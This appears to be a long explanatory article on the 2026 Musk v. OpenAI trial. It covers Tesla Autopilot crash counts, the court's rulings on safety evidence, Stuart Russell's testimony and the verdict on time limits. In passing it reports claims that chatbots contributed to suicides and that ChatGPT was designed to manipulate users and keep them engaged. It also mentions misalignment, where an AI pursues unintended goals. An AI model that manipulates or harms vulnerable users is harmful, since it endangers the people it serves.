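| The car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system | 1 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 4 |
| Autopilot was unrelated or not fully engaged | 7 |
| NHTSA could not determine what happened | 4 |

NHTSA therefore set aside 15 of the 29 fatal crashes. The 13 crashes in the first row killed 14 people. Altman's figure covers a longer period and may include other countries, so these numbers don't disprove it, but they show how much a raw count can shrink when someone examines each case. No independent body has examined each of the deaths linked to ChatGPT in this way.

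Even in the crashes that NHTSA kept, the driver usually shared the blame. An attentive driver would have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact in 59 of the 109 crashes in which the Tesla hit something ahead and NHTSA had good data on timing. But NHTSA also blamed Tesla, because Autopilot did too little to make drivers pay attention and its name encouraged them to trust it too much. When it closed the case, NHTSA said "foreseeable driver misuse" had played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes. Tesla had already recalled every car with Autopilot in December 2023.

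A jury has also found Tesla partly responsible for a death. In 2019, George McGee dropped his phone while driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV and the two people beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon. In August 2025, jurors found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $243 million, including $200 million to punish the company. A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

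Tesla may still get the verdict overturned. In July, Florida's attorney general asked a federal appeals court to throw it out or at least reduce the punitive damages, and Alabama and Georgia joined in, Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported. (Florida had sued OpenAI only a month earlier.)

In January 2026, Altman had better evidence that Autopilot had contributed to deaths than Musk had about ChatGPT. A regulator had found a safety defect in Autopilot and a jury had found Tesla partly responsible for a death, while the claims against OpenAI were still untested.

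The tallies could also be too low. Carmakers must report serious crashes to NHTSA if driver assistance was on within 30 seconds of the impact, but Tesla blacks out the description of the crash in nearly all its reports. Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* matched the remaining details to local news and, by October 2026, had found nine fatal crashes that the press had covered as ordinary accidents. In one, a truck hit a Tesla from behind after the car had stopped in a lane of a Florida interstate, and state troopers could not explain why it had stopped. This doesn't prove that driver assistance caused any of the nine crashes, but it shows that a death can be missing from a public count for years, and the same can happen with a death after conversations with a chatbot.

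### Does the comparison answer Musk?

Even if Autopilot had killed 50 people, that would not make ChatGPT any safer. The comparison has some force as an attack on Musk's credibility, because a man who tells people to keep their families away from a product over nine reported deaths should be willing to discuss a larger number linked to his own. It might also be evidence of how Musk's companies treat safety, but Tesla and xAI are different companies with different engineers, and the evidence about xAI itself is much more useful.

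Altman also used the numbers inconsistently. He explained the deaths linked to ChatGPT partly by its enormous number of users, but made no such allowance for Tesla, whose customers probably drive more miles with driver assistance than any other carmaker's, as Electrek acknowledges. Comparing Autopilot with ordinary driving would require the number of deaths per mile on similar roads. NHTSA found that even Tesla did not know about every crash, because its cars mostly report only those that set off an airbag or a similar device. Airbags go off in only 18% of the crashes that police record.

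Musk says Autopilot improves safety, and that could be true even if it has contributed to 50 deaths, provided it has prevented more. OpenAI could make the same argument about ChatGPT. Neither Musk nor Altman acknowledged that this argument could apply to the other's product.

The comparison may even hurt OpenAI. Tesla usually blames fatal crashes on drivers misusing the system, and OpenAI similarly says Adam Raine misused ChatGPT. NHTSA didn't think misuse excused Tesla, because the company could have foreseen it and designed the car to prevent it. The Florida jury held Tesla partly responsible even though McGee was looking for his phone. If Altman thinks those deaths count against Tesla, it is hard to see why a suicidal teenager's breach of the terms of use should excuse OpenAI. The moral argument is the same, although product law treats cars and chatbots differently in some ways.

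### After the deposition came out

Musk made the remark while answering a lawyer's questions, five months before his testimony became public in late February. Some of the coverage still made it sound like a new attack. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Tells Sam Altman's OpenAI In Court To Check ChatGPT's Safety* presented it as part of a legal strategy in which Musk had "urged the court" to consider ChatGPT's record.

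IBTimes UK also softened Musk's flat denial. In its paraphrase, there were "no reports" of similar harm linked to Grok.

The article quotes no reply from OpenAI or xAI. OpenAI would have had good reasons to keep quiet, since the trial was two months away and more than a dozen plaintiffs were suing it over harm they blamed on ChatGPT. Their lawyers could have used anything it said about who was responsible.

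Reporters responded to the charge by mentioning Grok's sexual images. IBTimes UK did so near the end of its article, and Bizz Buzz noted that xAI also faced safety controversies. This was fair to readers, who might otherwise have thought Musk was a neutral judge, but the images are poor evidence about suicide.

The deposition is also listed in the incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It is labelled an "incident", meaning that AI has already done harm, rather than a "hazard", meaning only that it could. The label is not an official finding that ChatGPT caused deaths. Software wrote both the summary and the reasons for the label, and the page carries a notice against reporting its contents as the OECD's official view.

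The entry's reasoning is also poor. Neither a lawsuit nor an investigation confirms anything by itself, but according to the entry, their existence "confirms that these harms have materialized". The event was Musk's deposition, and the entry adds no evidence about any death.

The families' lawyers had already made a broader complaint than Musk's. In November 2025, Meetali Jain, who runs the Tech Justice Law Project, called ChatGPT a product designed to "manipulate and distort reality" and keep people using it at any cost. "The time for OpenAI regulating itself is over," she said in a statement that Harrison Dupré quotes. Jain was speaking for one side in the lawsuits and wasn't comparing OpenAI with xAI. But she wanted rules requiring companies to show their products are safe before releasing them, which would presumably cover Grok too. Harrison Dupré noted that people had also had crises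 while using Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot.

When a Vanity Fair interviewer asked Altman about Sophie Rottenberg, an OpenAI publicist cut in with "I'd like to move on", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Publicist Tells Journalist to 'Move On' When Sam Altman Is Asked* (2026). Altman did say that questions about AI and mental health were "some of the hardest" that developers face.

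## How much did the jury hear about safety, and what did it decide?

The jury heard a good deal about safety, but it decided only that Musk had sued too late. It did not rule on whether OpenAI had neglected safety or whether xAI was more careful.

No published account of the trial appears to mention the jurors hearing Musk's remark about suicides. KTVU's log skips three days in May but covers both days on which OpenAI's lawyer questioned Musk, and the passages it records from his deposition are about other subjects. The official transcript would show whether the jurors heard the remark.

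### Why the remark was hard to use

Musk's deposition was more useful to OpenAI than to Musk. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure let a party use an opponent's deposition "for any purpose", even if the opponent is sitting in the courtroom. The hearsay rule doesn't prevent this either. Judges usually exclude statements made outside the trial because nobody can cross-examine the speaker, but a party whose own words are used against him can hardly object on that ground, since he can testify and explain them.

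Musk's deposition claim would have been hearsay if his own lawyers had offered it to prove that Grok was safer. They would normally have had to ask him again in court, where OpenAI could object to the question and challenge his answer. There are exceptions, such as when a lawyer accuses a witness of recently making something up. The other side can then sometimes show that the witness said the same thing before the supposed reason to lie arose.

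Another exception probably made the remark unattractive to OpenAI too. When one side uses part of a deposition, the other can insist that the jury also hear any other part that fairness requires. If William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, had played the half of the sentence about Grok and then confronted Musk with Grok's record, Musk's lawyers could have demanded the other half, and the jurors would have heard Musk say that people had died because of ChatGPT. By then, families had sued OpenAI over at least seven suicides.

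Musk's lawyers would have had trouble presenting his claim about ChatGPT and suicides to the jury, because "apparently" suggests that he had no personal knowledge of the deaths. If they had asked him in court whether ChatGPT had caused any, Savitt could have objected before he answered.

Savitt used the deposition mainly to hold Musk to his earlier testimony. On April 29, when Musk resisted giving yes-or-no answers, Savitt repeatedly read the jury his earlier sworn answers, including his admission that he had been mistaken about donating $100 million. The next day, Savitt suggested that Musk's account of what he had read in a 2018 term sheet had changed since he first gave it under oath, according to Piedmont Exedra.

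### What the judge allowed before the trial

Judge Gonzalez Rogers set most of the limits on safety evidence a month before the trial, in Pretrial Order No. 2, filed on March 25, 2026, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Musk had asked her to exclude all evidence about xAI's business practices and Grok. She refused most of that request, writing that his involvement in xAI was "highly relevant", especially xAI's corporate structure and how far it competed with OpenAI, because his credibility and possible financial incentives were at issue.

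She granted the rest of the request, saying she would not allow a "mini-trial" about xAI and the details of its articles of incorporation. In the order, she also used that term for OpenAI's negotiations with two state attorneys general, a law firm's investigation of Altman's 2023 dismissal, and an expert witness's family litigation. In each case she was trying to stop a side issue from taking over the trial, and her limits hurt OpenAI as well as Musk. For instance, OpenAI could not tell the jury that neither attorney general had objected to its restructuring.

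Musk's remark about suicides was probably in the testimony that his lawyers attached to their motion. If so, OpenAI could still try to use it. But the judge had rejected only the objections in that motion, so Musk's lawyers could have raised others at the trial.

Another part of the order concerned Stuart Russell, Musk's expert on AI safety, who proposed to give four opinions:

1. AI is a powerful technology that will transform society.
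2. Without more investment and a better understanding of how to control it, AI carries substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and wider harm to society.
3. Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the risks.
4. If nobody deals with the risks adequately, they could become catastrophic.

Gonzalez Rogers admitted the first three. OpenAI had objected that Russell had no opinion on its safety practices, but she thought his evidence could help jurors decide whether the company had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit. She also rejected the argument that he would unfairly prejudice the jury against OpenAI, partly because Musk also had a for-profit AI company.

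The judge excluded the fourth opinion because Russell had cited other people's estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction without analyzing them. Musk's side confirmed that he did not adopt the estimates as his own. An expert can rely on other people's work, but can't simply pass their opinions on to a jury.

This ruling was ambiguous. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that the opinion was too prejudicial "to the extent it relies on unsupported assertions of such probabilities", which might mean that Russell could discuss catastrophe if he left out the numbers. But in the next sentence she granted OpenAI's request to exclude the fourth opinion, without repeating that qualification. The two sides argued about this again during the trial.

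The order excluded one piece of evidence that might have helped Musk on safety. On May 17, 2024, a former OpenAI executive posted his reasons for leaving. The judge did not name him, but he was almost certainly Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very powerful AI. Leike wrote that day that safety had lost out to "shiny products". Musk's lawyers said they wanted the posts only to show why he hadn't sued earlier. The judge replied that this made no sense, because Musk had already said he hired lawyers to investigate in 2023.

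She was more lenient about an article in The Economist by Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former OpenAI directors who had voted to dismiss Altman. They argued that AI companies can't be trusted to govern themselves under pressure to make a profit. Because they wrote it, she let Musk's lawyers use the parts of their depositions that discussed it.

### Musk's answers on April 29

Near the end of his second day on the stand, Musk conceded that running an AI company for profit creates a safety risk, at xAI as well as OpenAI. Savitt then asked what he knew about OpenAI's safety work. Musk said the company couldn't be safe because it was trying to make a profit, Axios reported. That answer was hard to reconcile with his concession, since xAI was trying to make a profit too. Savitt also asked whether he had ever looked at what OpenAI published about safety on its website. "I don't think it has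 credibility," Musk replied, which left unclear whether he had read any of it.

Savitt also asked Musk whether he knew what a "safety card" was. Musk smiled and said, "Safety card? Why would it be a card?" Savitt presumably meant a system card.

This exchange is less damaging than it first appears, because "safety card" is an informal name that Musk may not have recognized, or he may have been joking. But xAI had published at least two such reports, and he could easily have worked out what Savitt, OpenAI's lawyer, meant. Seven months earlier, Musk had sworn that xAI prioritized safety more than OpenAI did, yet he gave no sign of knowing what OpenAI did about safety when Savitt asked him.

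Savitt came closest to Grok's scandals when he suggested that xAI had trained it on racist and sexist material. Musk answered that reading something racist or sexist doesn't make a person racist or sexist. That is true of people, but a language model learns by imitating its training text, so racist text makes racist replies more likely. Every large chatbot has probably learned from some racist text, though, and developers can train it afterwards not to repeat what it learned. Savitt would have done better to ask what xAI did about this, but the published accounts don't show that he did.

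AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* says that Savitt brought up Musk's opposition to state regulation of AI, although Musk had supported California's SB 1047. The wiki also says the judge thought Musk's testimony might have "opened the door" to more questions about xAI.

### The dispute over Tumbler Ridge

The judge stopped Savitt's questions about the safety of AI companies, but after the day's testimony she told the lawyers that he could return to the subject within limits. Musk's lawyers then proposed asking about Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia where a person who had talked extensively with ChatGPT went on a killing spree earlier in 2026. TechCrunch's *On the stand, Elon Musk can’t escape his own tweets* reports that the judge said she did not want to hear about scandals caused by AI models, but that xAI's and OpenAI's approaches to safety were "fair game".

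The judge does not seem to have ruled on suicides. But if she didn't want to hear about a mass shooting linked to ChatGPT, she probably wouldn't have wanted to hear about suicides linked to it, or about Grok's sexual images. Lawyers could therefore properly ask about Musk's deposition claim that xAI prioritized safety, but probably not about his claims about deaths caused by chatbots.

The distinction between a company's approach to safety and what its products do is a little artificial, because the products' behavior is some of the best evidence of how well the approach works. Jurors who heard only about policies and staff would have learned what each company intended, but a company can ignore its own policies. Still, the judge had good reasons for the distinction. To judge ChatGPT's part in the shooting fairly, the jurors would have needed the conversations, evidence about the killer's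 history, and probably experts on both sides. OpenAI would then have wanted to examine Grok in the same way. None of this would have helped the jurors decide whether Musk had attached conditions to his donations.

Savitt seems to have made little use of the permission. The next day, according to Piedmont Exedra, he established that xAI was a for-profit business and had not made its latest models open source, and he asked about Musk's bid for OpenAI's assets. He also asked why Musk had kept quiet about xAI when he signed the pause letter. These questions were more about Musk's motives and consistency than about what xAI did to make Grok safe.

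OpenAI may have avoided raising Grok's behaviour because it did not want to argue in public that a chatbot's maker is to blame for what the chatbot does, when it was fighting that argument in lawsuits over suicides. Axios similarly guessed that the company might be avoiding the subject because the law on what chatbots do is so unsettled.

Savitt asked Musk whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, which means training its own model on their answers. Musk said "partly", and that AI companies generally did this. A model trained this way can pick up the other model's good and bad behaviour, so some of Grok's behaviour may come from OpenAI's training. This makes Musk's contempt for OpenAI's safety work look odd, though it doesn't show that Grok is unsafe.

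### "There are boundaries"

The judge also grew impatient with Musk's own warnings about AI. After he told the jury about one threat to humanity, she said, "They got it. It's enough," according to the San Francisco Chronicle, which SFist (2026) cites. On April 30 he told the jurors that robots had to be safe to avoid "a Terminator situation". When his lawyer, Steven Molo, asked about the worst case, Musk said it was AI killing everyone. Before he left the stand, the judge told him not to make such statements again.

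The judge and Molo had already had the same argument that morning, before the jurors came in. Molo had prepared a slide for Russell's testimony that mentioned the risk of a catastrophe, and OpenAI objected. Molo argued that her March order barred only numerical estimates of the risk. The order's wording gave him some support, but the judge said that Russell could not discuss catastrophe or extinction at all.

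NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that Molo called it ironic to hide accepted risks from the jury when OpenAI presented itself as a company that tried to prevent them. "We all could die because of AI," he said. The judge also found it ironic that Musk was building the same technology. She suspected that plenty of people would not want to put "the future of humanity in Mr. Musk's hands", but said this didn't matter either.

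She said, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (also quoted in Fortune, 2026), but added that a federal court might hold one someday. NTD reports that she accepted that safety was an issue in the case, "but there are boundaries".

Molo had a reasonable point. Musk said he had founded OpenAI because he feared a catastrophe, and the jurors might have believed him more readily if an independent expert had told them the fear was respectable. But they did not need an expert to understand the fear, because Musk had already told them several times that AI might kill everyone. They did not hear the judge's comment about Musk, at least not in court.

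### Stuart Russell's testimony

Russell took the stand on Monday, May 4. He was Musk's only expert on the technology itself and charged $5,000 an hour, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* reported that he described several dangers, including cyberattacks and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

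His main point was that companies competing to develop AGI each have a reason to hurry, even if they know that hurrying is dangerous, because they expect whoever gets there first to gain an enormous advantage. He told the jury that pursuing AGI was in tension with keeping it safe. SecurityWeek paraphrased him as saying that this "winner take all" struggle was itself threatening humanity. If that is close to his words, the jurors heard something quite like the opinion that the judge had barred.

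OpenAI's lawyers used their cross-examination to show that Russell had not evaluated the company's corporate structure or its particular safety policies, according to AIChief, which republished a TechCrunch report. A juror could therefore accept all of his testimony and still not know whether OpenAI was careful.

Russell's argument also fits Musk's case less well than it seems to. Musk said that the danger came from profit and that a nonprofit would avoid it. But the race Russell described would also put pressure on a nonprofit that wanted to reach AGI before Google, as OpenAI's founders did. Investors, who want a return, probably make the pressure worse. Still, keeping OpenAI a nonprofit would not have ended the race, and Musk had added another competitor to it by founding xAI.

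### What OpenAI's witnesses said about Musk and safety

OpenAI's witnesses told the jury that Musk himself had wanted to race. The rule that let Savitt read from Musk's deposition also let the witnesses repeat what Musk had told them years earlier.

Brockman described a February 2018 meeting where Musk told the staff he was leaving to develop AGI at Tesla. According to Brockman, Musk said he would not work on safety there because catching up was more important, explaining, "If the sheep are dictating safety and the wolves are not, there's no purpose."

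Josh Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, attended a staff meeting about Musk's departure that month, probably the same meeting. He testified on May 13 that Musk seemed to want to build AGI very fast because he was afraid of what someone else might do with it. Achiam thought this "obviously unsafe and reckless" and challenged him in front of everyone. Musk snapped and called him a jackass. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, later gave Achiam a golden donkey-shaped trophy with the words "Never stop being a jackass for safety."

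Both witnesses had a lot of money at stake. Achiam testified that his share of OpenAI was worth more than $50 million, and Musk's lawyers put Brockman's at about $30 billion. But the trophy would be hard to fabricate later, and Musk gave a similar reason for founding xAI in 2023, saying that others would go ahead whether or not he did. If the two accounts are right, Musk did care about the danger but thought the best protection was for him to get there first.

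Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, gave the most direct testimony about OpenAI's practices. "It has not been my experience that OpenAI has prioritized profit over safety," he said. He testified that about 200 people worked on safety there, some training the models to respond properly and others monitoring how people used them after release.

Kolter is an expert on AI safety, but he leads the board's safety committee and was partly defending his own work. He could speak from experience only about the period after he joined. The number of staff is easier to check than his opinion, but it shows how much OpenAI spends on safety, not whether its leaders listen to safety staff. The jurors heard no comparable number for xAI, and Devin Kim's claims that its safety staff was tiny became public only after the trial.

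### Altman's testimony

Altman testified on May 12, arguing that OpenAI had needed a for-profit company because it had no other way to raise enough money to develop AI that was both powerful and safe, Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reported. This reversed Musk's argument, because if careful research on the most powerful systems costs billions, a nonprofit that can't raise the money has no influence over how anyone builds them.

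Molo pointed out that other nonprofits raise billions in donations, including Stanford, which had raised more than $3 billion in a year. Altman didn't believe he could have raised anything like the $200 billion that OpenAI's nonprofit now had. But most of that is the value of its stake in the business, which shows financial success but is little help in judging whether the business was safe.

Altman also said that investors could not force OpenAI to release something dangerous. If OpenAI decided for safety reasons not to sell some of its research, he testified, Microsoft could not sell it either. That is a real protection if the contract works as he described, but it depends on OpenAI's leaders holding back when they would lose money by doing so.

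Altman's strongest argument about safety concerned control. He said the founders had started OpenAI partly because they thought no single person should control AGI, however good that person's intentions were. In the 2017 talks, he said, Musk initially wanted total control of any for-profit company and 90% of the shares. Altman described "a particularly hair-raising moment" when the others asked Musk what would happen if he died, and Musk said that perhaps control should pass to his children.

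The story is a good argument against making Musk the guardian of AGI, but it doesn't show that Altman would be a better one. Molo concentrated on that weakness, first asking Altman, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman said, "I believe so." Molo then went through what former colleagues had said about him, including Ilya Sutskever, who told the board in 2023 that Altman showed a consistent pattern of lying. The jury had already seen Mira Murati's video testimony that Altman gave her false information about a safety review. Jurors who believed her had reason to discount what he told them about safety.

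### The closing arguments

Safety had almost disappeared from the case by the closing arguments on May 14, judging by KTVU's account. Molo told the jury that Musk had wanted OpenAI to remain "essentially a philanthropic endeavor", and that Altman and Brockman had used it to enrich themselves and Microsoft. He compared OpenAI to a university endowment, whose managers accept less than they could earn at a hedge fund partly because they believe in the university's mission.

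He could have linked this to safety more directly. Ten days earlier, he had told Brockman that OpenAI's charitable mission was to develop "safe AI for the benefit of humanity." If that was the mission, neglecting safety could have been a breach. But proving that would have required evidence about what OpenAI did, which Russell had not provided, and it was much easier to prove that people had made money.

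Sarah Eddy asked in her closing argument why xAI wasn't a nonprofit. The jurors had heard Musk's answer two weeks before, when Savitt asked him why he had never formed a nonprofit to pursue AGI. "I did. I created OpenAI," he said. "Why would I create another one?" Piedmont Exedra's reporter thought it was his best moment under cross-examination. It is a good line, but it doesn't really explain xAI. If the first nonprofit had failed because its leaders betrayed it, Musk could have founded a second one and kept control of it.

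Molo also told the jurors that Musk was "not asking for money". Musk planned to give any damages to OpenAI's charitable arm, but the judge had already forbidden his lawyers to say this. She told Molo to retract the statement or drop the claim for billions of dollars. He apologized, and she told the jury that Musk was seeking damages.

### The verdict

The jurors began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on Monday, May 18, and reached a unanimous verdict in less than two hours. They found that Musk had missed the deadline for bringing his claims. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict as her own and dismissed the claims the same day.

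Musk did not add Microsoft to the federal case until November 2024, three months after he filed it, so that claim had its own cut-off date. The American Bazaar gives all three:

| Claim | Time limit | Too late if the claim arose before |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | 3 years | August 5, 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | 2 years | August 5, 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting the breach (Microsoft) | 3 years | November 14, 2021 |

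(The Ringer (2026) gives the first two limits the wrong way round.)

Musk said he had not sued sooner because there had been nothing to sue over. When his lawyer asked why he had not sued in 2018, he said that thinking someone might steal your car is not the same as someone stealing it. He said Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 investments had not broken any promise, because they limited how much Microsoft could earn. In his account, the breach came later, when most of the nonprofit's value moved to the business.

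The comparison is fair up to a point, because nobody can sue over a theft that hasn't happened. But it left Musk with the difficult task of arguing that OpenAI's early deals were innocent enough not to start the time limit for suing, while its later ones were serious enough to justify damages of up to $150 billion. The difference depended largely on the profit limits. When Savitt asked whether capped profits were acceptable, Musk said, "It depends on how high the cap is." Musk had received a draft of the subsidiary's terms in 2018, so Savitt could ask why he hadn't checked.

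The most damaging evidence was probably a post Musk wrote on September 24, 2020. Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced it was giving Microsoft an exclusive license to GPT-3, a predecessor of the model behind ChatGPT. A Twitter user tagged Musk and complained that OpenAI was supposed to make the technology available to everyone. Musk replied, "This does seem like the opposite of open. OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft."

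Russell Cohen, Microsoft's lawyer, got Musk to agree that he had described himself as "literal" and as someone who said what he meant. Cohen then showed Musk the post. Musk said he had meant it at the time, but that Altman had later reassured him that OpenAI was keeping to its mission and was free to release its technology. Cohen asked him nothing more about the post.

The jury could have accepted Musk's explanation. A worried donor who is reassured by a trustee has a decent excuse for not calling a lawyer, and Gonzalez Rogers had found in January that the evidence did not show Altman telling Musk how much of the nonprofit's property had moved to the business. But Musk said he had given his money on two conditions, one of which was that OpenAI be open source, and in September 2020 he wrote publicly that it was doing the opposite. Given that post, it is hard to conclude that he had no reason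 to investigate for another year.

The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about the deadlines and never reached the accusations themselves, according to The Decoder (2026). Nobody can say exactly which evidence persuaded them, but stronger safety evidence would probably not have changed the result. Even if Russell had convinced them that AI might end humanity, they would still have had to decide when Musk should have known what OpenAI was doing.

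### What the verdict left undecided

Musk complained that he had lost on a "calendar technicality", and he was right that neither the judge nor the jury had ruled on the merits. But in a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he also wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves by stealing a charity and that "the only question is WHEN they did it!" The verdict doesn't support that, because the jurors didn't find that anyone had stolen anything, or even that Musk's donations had created a charitable trust.

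The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had put profit ahead of safety, so neither company can fairly cite the verdict as a judgment on its safety record. The jury also did not consider the postponed competition claims or OpenAI's countersuit.

The decision removed the threat that the court would undo OpenAI's restructuring, and it could clear the way for the company to sell shares to the public (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

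The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk attacked Gonzalez Rogers as a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as a "fig leaf". The decision was legally hers, but all nine jurors had agreed on it. She said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported their finding, which was why she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

She gave that explanation in court and does not appear to have published a written opinion. The federal rules require a judge who uses an advisory jury to make findings of fact, but let her state them aloud on the record. If her findings were brief, Musk's lawyers might argue on appeal that they were inadequate.

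Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, because the ruling had set a precedent for looting charities. A trial judge's decision does not bind other courts, so it set no such precedent, and this one was about the deadline for suing. The judge suggested that Musk would have a hard time on appeal. When he should have known about the alleged breach is a question of fact, and appeals courts overturn a trial judge's findings of fact only if they are clearly wrong. He would have a better chance if he could show a legal mistake, such as a wrong instruction to the jury about when the time limit began.

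As of early December 2026, the Ninth Circuit does not appear to have ruled, and public reports don't make clear how far the appeal has got. The postponed claims may be one reason for delay, because a party normally can't appeal until the trial court has dealt with the whole case, unless the judge enters a separate judgment on the finished part. If Musk won the appeal, the Ninth Circuit would probably send the case back to the trial court in Oakland to decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise to him.
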